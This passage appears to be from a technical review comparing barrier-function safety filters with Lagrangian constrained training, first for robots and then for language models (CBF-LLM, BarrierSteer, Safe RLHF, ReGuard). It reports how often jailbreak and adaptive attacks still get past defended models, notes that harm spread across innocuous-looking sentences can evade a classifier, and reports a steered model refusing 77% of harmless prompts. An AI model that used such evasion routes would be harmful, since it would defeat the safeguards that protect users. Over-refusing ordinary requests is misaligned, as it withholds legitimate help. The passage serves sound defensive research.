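AutoSafe's lack of violations on the last two tasks depended on a reserve that made the safe controller take over completely at half the margin. Without this reserve, it averaged one violation on each task, but its return on the quadruped rose to 3,485.

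The earlier benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues compares filters more cleanly because every filter used the same safe set, with ten runs per learning algorithm. On the quadrotor, unfiltered agents still broke the limits after training had converged. But these agents were trained without a Lagrange multiplier, so the benchmark cannot show whether a filter is better than constrained training.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* compares filtered agents with CPO, a constrained training method, but on unequal terms. The filtered agents had 256 units in each hidden layer, while CPO had 64. The researchers also tried several thresholds for the critic-based filter and kept the best, but ran CPO as released. With more training, CPO matched the filtered agents' return on the goal task.

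### What a fair test would hold equal

The Koopman filter received 12,000 recorded transitions, equal to 8% of the training steps on CartPole, and a formula for each limit. The Lagrangian agent had to learn the limits from its cost signal. A fair test could give the Lagrangian agent's critics the same transitions and penalize the agent for every shortfall in the barrier condition, not only for violations. The Recovery RL experiments came close to such a test because both methods used the same critic and recorded failures.

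The filtered agent was also protected by a penalty on its proposed actions. In the CBF-RL navigation experiments, such a penalty alone produced most of the benefit that remained once the filter was off. To separate the penalty's effect from the filter's, Kushwaha and Biron's comparison would need an agent with the penalty but no filter, and a test of the trained policy with the filter off.

Tuning affects the results of both approaches. Spoor and colleagues found that the multiplier needed to meet a budget differed from task to task, so using one setting for all tasks puts a Lagrangian method at a disadvantage. Kushwaha and Biron used the same η and slack weight throughout their main comparison, but they designed the barrier separately for each kind of robot. It would be fairer to try the same number of settings for each method, then use new training runs for the final scores. Three runs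 are too few when returns vary as much as 34.0 ± 33.4.

The two approaches are also designed to meet different requirements. The Lagrangian agent should keep its average number of unsafe steps within a budget, while the filter should prevent every violation. A count of violations therefore ranks an agent that uses eight of its ten budgeted unsafe steps below a filter that allows one, even though only the agent met its requirement. A fair test would set the same requirement for both in advance. If no violation is acceptable, the Lagrangian agent should train with a budget at or near zero, and the results should include the share of episodes with any violation. If the requirement is an average, a filter that prevents every violation may give up reward for more safety than is required.

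Designers can also combine the two approaches. *Exploring Under Constraints with Model-Based Actor-Critic and Safety Filters* (Agha, Kayalibay and colleagues, 2025) adds filters to constrained training because constrained policies often miss strict safety requirements while still learning. Q-Barrier's comparison with SCARED also tested a filter added to a multiplier. A fair test should therefore include a combined agent.

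### Runtime and changed conditions

A Lagrangian agent needs no extra computation after training, because the multiplier is used only to train the policy. Cao and colleagues measured 2.4 to 4.3 milliseconds per action for this agent, about the same as for plain SAC. The barrier filter took 8.0 to 8.9 milliseconds because it solves a quadratic program at every step. These figures come from a single run per method. The cart-pole acts 50 times per second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per action, so either method is fast enough. The quadruped acts 200 times per second, so the barrier filter would miss its 5-millisecond deadline.

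Much of this time depends on the implementation, because a filter with a single constraint can use the projection formula instead of a solver. AutoSafe took 2.8 to 4.3 milliseconds. Simplex was faster than plain SAC on all four tasks, as it replaces the neural network with a simple matrix multiplication whenever the safe controller takes over. Krasowski and colleagues add that small numerical errors can leave a projection without a solution, so it needs a fallback too.

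If the permitted range for the cart shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1 metres, a designer can change one number in the filter, provided that some action still satisfies the new condition. A Lagrangian agent normally has to be retrained. A change in the robot itself is harder for both approaches. Extra friction makes the filter's model wrong, but the filter can detect that |c·r| now exceeds ρ by comparing its predictions with what happens. Kushwaha and Biron recommend this check during training, when the policy keeps changing. A Lagrangian policy has no such model to check, so a rise in cost may be the first sign of the change.

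None of these studies exposed a filter and a Lagrangian agent to the same change. Cao and colleagues tested only AutoSafe with moving obstacles. They recomputed its safe region as two obstacles closed in on the cart from either side, and the cart reached its moving target without a violation.

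## Language models: checking each token against a barrier

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program picks one and appends it to the text. In *CBF-LLM*, Miyaoka and Inoue (2024) treated text generation as a control problem in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. A filter rejects tokens that would move the text too quickly towards undesirable content.

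For a language model, the next state is certain because appending a token to a text has only one possible result, whereas the robot filters had to predict the next state with models that could be wrong. The uncertainty is instead in the barrier function. Nobody has a formula for how harmful a text is, so Miyaoka and Inoue use the score of a classifier, a network that sorts texts into categories.

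### From a classifier to a token filter

Their experiments aim for text with a positive tone, which is easier to test than harmlessness. A sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa gives each text a positive, a neutral and a negative score, which add up to 1. The barrier function is

h = positive score − the larger of the other two.

A text with scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has h = 0.5. A token passes if

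h(text + token) ≥ γ · h(text),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. This is the discrete barrier condition with γ = 1 − η. The program goes through the tokens from the most to the least probable until 30 have passed. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest.

Suppose the text is "The new manager is friendly", with h = 0.6, and only three tokens could come next.

| Filter | Lowest permitted score | "and" (h = 0.62) | "though" (h = 0.35) | "but" (h = 0.20) |
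|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| γ = 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |
| γ = 0.8 | 0.48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0, the filter is an ordinary blocklist, which rejects a token only if it makes the text non-positive. With γ = 0.5, it also rejects "but", which lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.2, although the text stays positive. With γ = 1, it rejects any token that lowers the score.

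Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* that this masking changes the model's probabilities as little as possible, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Projection likewise makes the smallest possible change to a robot's motor commands. The divergence equals −log of the total probability of the tokens that pass the check, which in the example is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36 for γ = 0.5 and −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69 for γ = 0.8.

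### Positive text from Llama 3

Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They took the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts, choosing openings that were positive but that Llama 3 continued in a non-positive way. The model then continued each opening for up to 30 tokens. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, rated how natural and how positive the results were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

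| Filter | Tokens rejected per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 (blocklist) | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

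Every filter made the text more positive and slightly less natural, but the barrier condition had little effect beyond that of the blocklist. For γ between 0 and 0.8, neither rating shows a clear trend, and with 50 texts per setting, the differences may be due to chance.

In their 2024 paper, Miyaoka and Inoue reported that the barrier needs fewer interventions than the blocklist. Over 100 continuations of a single opening, the blocklist rejected an average of 210 tokens per text, while the barrier rejected 138 with γ = 0.2 and 162 with γ = 0.7. The blocklist often let the score fall close to zero, where many of the possible next tokens fail the check. In the later test with 50 openings, the barrier rejected fewer tokens than the blocklist at two settings and more at the other three.

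### When the score and the meaning differ

The sentiment classifier was trained on complete texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue warn that a score for "It is a" may mean little. They give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which the filter would wrongly stop because "clumsy" lowers the score before the second half can raise it.

They therefore also tested a version that checks three tokens at a time. It collects several three-token continuations that pass, then picks one according to the model's probabilities. They compared it with a method that takes the highest-scoring of several continuations, even if it isn't positive. With two candidates, that method produced non-positive text 30% of the time, while the filter never did. The filtered text was also more natural (0.72 against 0.59). However, a three-token continuation is still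 too short to include both "clumsy" and "high aspirations".

Text that makes little sense can also score high. Setting γ = 1 required that the score never fall, and one continuation of "I agree with you on" met this requirement while ending in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely", "#fun" and the meaningless "#eaa".

Harm can also be spread over many tokens. Each sentence of a dangerous set of instructions may be harmless in isolation, and the classifier may flag the text only once the last step completes them. The filter can then block the last token, but the rest has already been generated. Text generation has one advantage over robot control, because a program can delete tokens that the user has not yet seen. *RBCBF* uses this by treating a violation as risk that has built up along the text, and going back to an earlier point to correct the model's probabilities from there.

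The proof that h stays at or above zero still holds, provided h starts there and some token passes at every step. Miyaoka and Inoue do not prove that such a token always exists. The proof also concerns only the classifier's score, so if the classifier gives a harmful text a score of 0.3, the filter will let it through.

### BarrierSteer: barriers on internal activations

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply the barrier before the model chooses a token. Their method, BarrierSteer, works on activations, the numbers the network computes in its inner layers as it processes text. A small neural network learns a barrier function that is positive for activations from safe responses and negative for those from unsafe ones.

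The training data is labelled by whole response, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening such as "Sure, here is". This may help the barrier detect a harmful answer early, but it also makes some token labels wrong.

Let z be the activations at the current token and z_prev those at the previous one. When h(z) is negative, BarrierSteer replaces the change z − z_prev with the nearest change u that satisfies

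∇h·u ≥ −αh(z).

This is a single linear constraint, so the projection formula from the cruise controller solves it. Suppose h was 0.5 at the previous token and is now −1. With α = 0.01, the change must raise the score by at least 0.01, to a first approximation. The corrected activations therefore score about 0.51, which reverses the whole drop.

Tran and colleagues tested four models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In the table, "known attacks" is the average success rate of nine attack methods. The harmful requests were new, but the training data came from the same nine methods. The adaptive attack, which was not used in training, tailors its prompts to the defended model. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first without BarrierSteer and then with it.

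| Model | Known attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

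BarrierSteer stopped almost all the known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma, with large differences between runs. The models stayed about as useful as before, except that Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half. Three other ways of steering activations caused the same loss on Qwen, so the barrier is probably not the cause.

A larger α makes the model safer and less useful. On Qwen, raising α from 0.01 to 1 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless prompts, and its general-knowledge score fell to 38%.

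Designers can train separate barriers for separate kinds of harm and merge them with the logarithmic formula that Chen and colleagues used for several obstacles. Merging 14 barriers cut Qwen's share of harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, while a single barrier cut it to 4.7% on average. The correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with at least 140 milliseconds for an earlier method that searches for corrected activations step by step.

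Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition near the current activations. They add that the guarantee depends on how well the learned barrier captures harm, and that it is not a strict guarantee about the generated text. They leave tests on the largest current models to future work.

### A fixed distance from the toxicity limit

An ordinary barrier lets a text come arbitrarily close to the limit, where a small classifier error can hide a violation. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that keeps the text a set distance from the limit. It builds on *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025), which describes how to control a model by changing only the internal representation of the first token.

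Both papers describe the network with differential equations in which depth takes the place of time. The idea comes from networks in which each layer adds a change to the previous layer's output. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that this resembles how a computer solves a differential equation in small steps. The match is close only if the steps are small enough.

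In Singh and colleagues' filter, h is the toxicity limit minus the toxicity score of the last token, and ε is the distance to keep. They define a barrier Lyapunov function

V = log( h / (h − ε) ),

which grows without bound as h falls towards ε, like the reciprocal barriers in the first section. With ε = 0.1, V is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 1.10 at h = 0.15 and 2.40 at h = 0.11. The filter also has a target distance h_c, here 0.3, and requires

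dV/dt ≤ −β·(V − V(h_c)).

With β = 2, a text at h = 0.15 must move away from the limit at a rate of at least 0.10, whereas an ordinary barrier would let it move closer. Changing the first token affects the last token's score only through the second derivative, so the filter needs a second score, as it did for Xiao and Belta's car. Singh and colleagues prove that h never falls below its starting value or h_c, whichever is lower, as long as the system stays in a region where the filter can influence the score and doesn't start out moving towards the limit too fast.

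Singh and colleagues simulated a miniature network with two tokens and one attention head, the component that passes information between tokens. Over 150 runs, the median closest distance to the limit was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with an ordinary barrier. No run crossed the limit, but 1.3% came closer to it than ε. They suspect that the simulation's time steps caused this, because the theorem assumes continuous correction. When an adversary disturbed the corrections slightly, 18% of runs crossed the limit with the new filter and 55% with the ordinary barrier.

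The extra distance required much stronger corrections, with an average strength of 24.2, compared with 0.43 for the ordinary barrier. The theorem sets no limit on this strength. It also covers only the idealised continuous-time model and a smooth toxicity score, while real language models have separate layers and choose tokens at random. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed systems.

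### Safe RLHF: a price on harmful responses

Unlike these filters, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) changes the model's weights, using the Lagrangian method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. With a single preference score, annotators have to weigh a helpful but dangerous answer against a safe refusal. Dai and colleagues asked them to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response as safe or unsafe using a list of 14 kinds of harm.

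One network, the reward model, learns to predict helpfulness from these data. Another, the cost model, learns to give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a cost of at most zero for every response, which is a barrier-like requirement. Because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, they replace it with

average cost + d ≤ 0,

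where d sets how strict the limit is. A Lagrange multiplier then rises or falls with the average cost, as in Safety Gym.

Because harmless responses have negative costs, they can offset a harmful one. With d = 1, costs of −4, −4, −4 and +6 meet the limit on average cost because their mean is −1.5. A token filter using the same cost model would be meant to stop the harmful response, but it would have to score unfinished text, whereas Safe RLHF scores complete responses.

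Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers looked for new prompts that still produced harmful answers. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful than the original. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes the preference data, also reports lower costs after such training, but those costs were scores from the cost model rather than human judgments.

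Later work has changed almost every part of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that take images as input. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that training a reward model, a cost model and a language model takes too much memory and computing power. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a constraint that holds with high probability.

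In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) apply the multiplier λ when the model generates responses instead of during training. They leave the language model unchanged and calculate λ once from a small set of prompts. The model then writes several responses to each new prompt, and the program picks the one with the highest reward − λ·cost.

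Suppose response A has a reward of 6 and a cost of 8, and response B has a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. With λ = 0.5, A scores 2 and B scores 3.5, so the program picks B. With λ = 0.2, A scores 4.4 and B scores 3.8, so it picks A. No cost is high enough to rule out a response, so this method still controls only the average cost. The method loses even that guarantee when applied to single tokens, and Chittepu and colleagues call that version a heuristic. In their tests, choosing among complete responses worked best and came close to methods that retrain the model.

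### Recovery instead of refusal

When a language model acts in the world, its text alone may not show whether it will cause harm. "Steer left" is harmless on an empty road but can be fatal next to a wall. Refusing to answer can be just as dangerous if the car is already heading for an obstacle. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the margin by outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a shopping budget.

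ReGuard is a guardrail language model with 1 billion parameters. It reads a description of the situation and learns a reachability value, which scores each action by the least safe moment that follows it. If an action's value is negative, ReGuard replaces the action with a safer one. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's weights, so the same guardrail can protect different models.

Pandya and colleagues first let ReGuard steer a simulated car past obstacles by itself. It reached the goal safely in 77% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of five general-purpose models without special training, did so in 40%, and a guardrail with direct access to the car's position did so in 85%. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, and detected only 56% of the actions after which it could no longer prevent a failure.

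They also compared it with a guardrail that stops the agent when the next action would cause a collision. The guardrail had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, and agents reached their goals no more often with it than without it. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because the warnings came too late. Warnings from one-step checks on walking robots also came too late.

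In a shopping task, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart below $50. ReGuard and the much larger GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the model that ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. In another test, ReGuard could only advise a driver simulated by a language model. Its advice raised the share of safe arrivals from 45% to 64%. When the driver listened only to urgent warnings, the share rose from 26% to 42%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the instruction in capitals. ReGuard's prompt already contained the correct steering direction, so this test measured how well it could persuade the driver.

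ReGuard learns from simulated failures, so it needs a simulator that shows what each action leads to. Roads and shopping carts are easy to simulate, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many other tasks for language-model agents have no reliable simulator yet.
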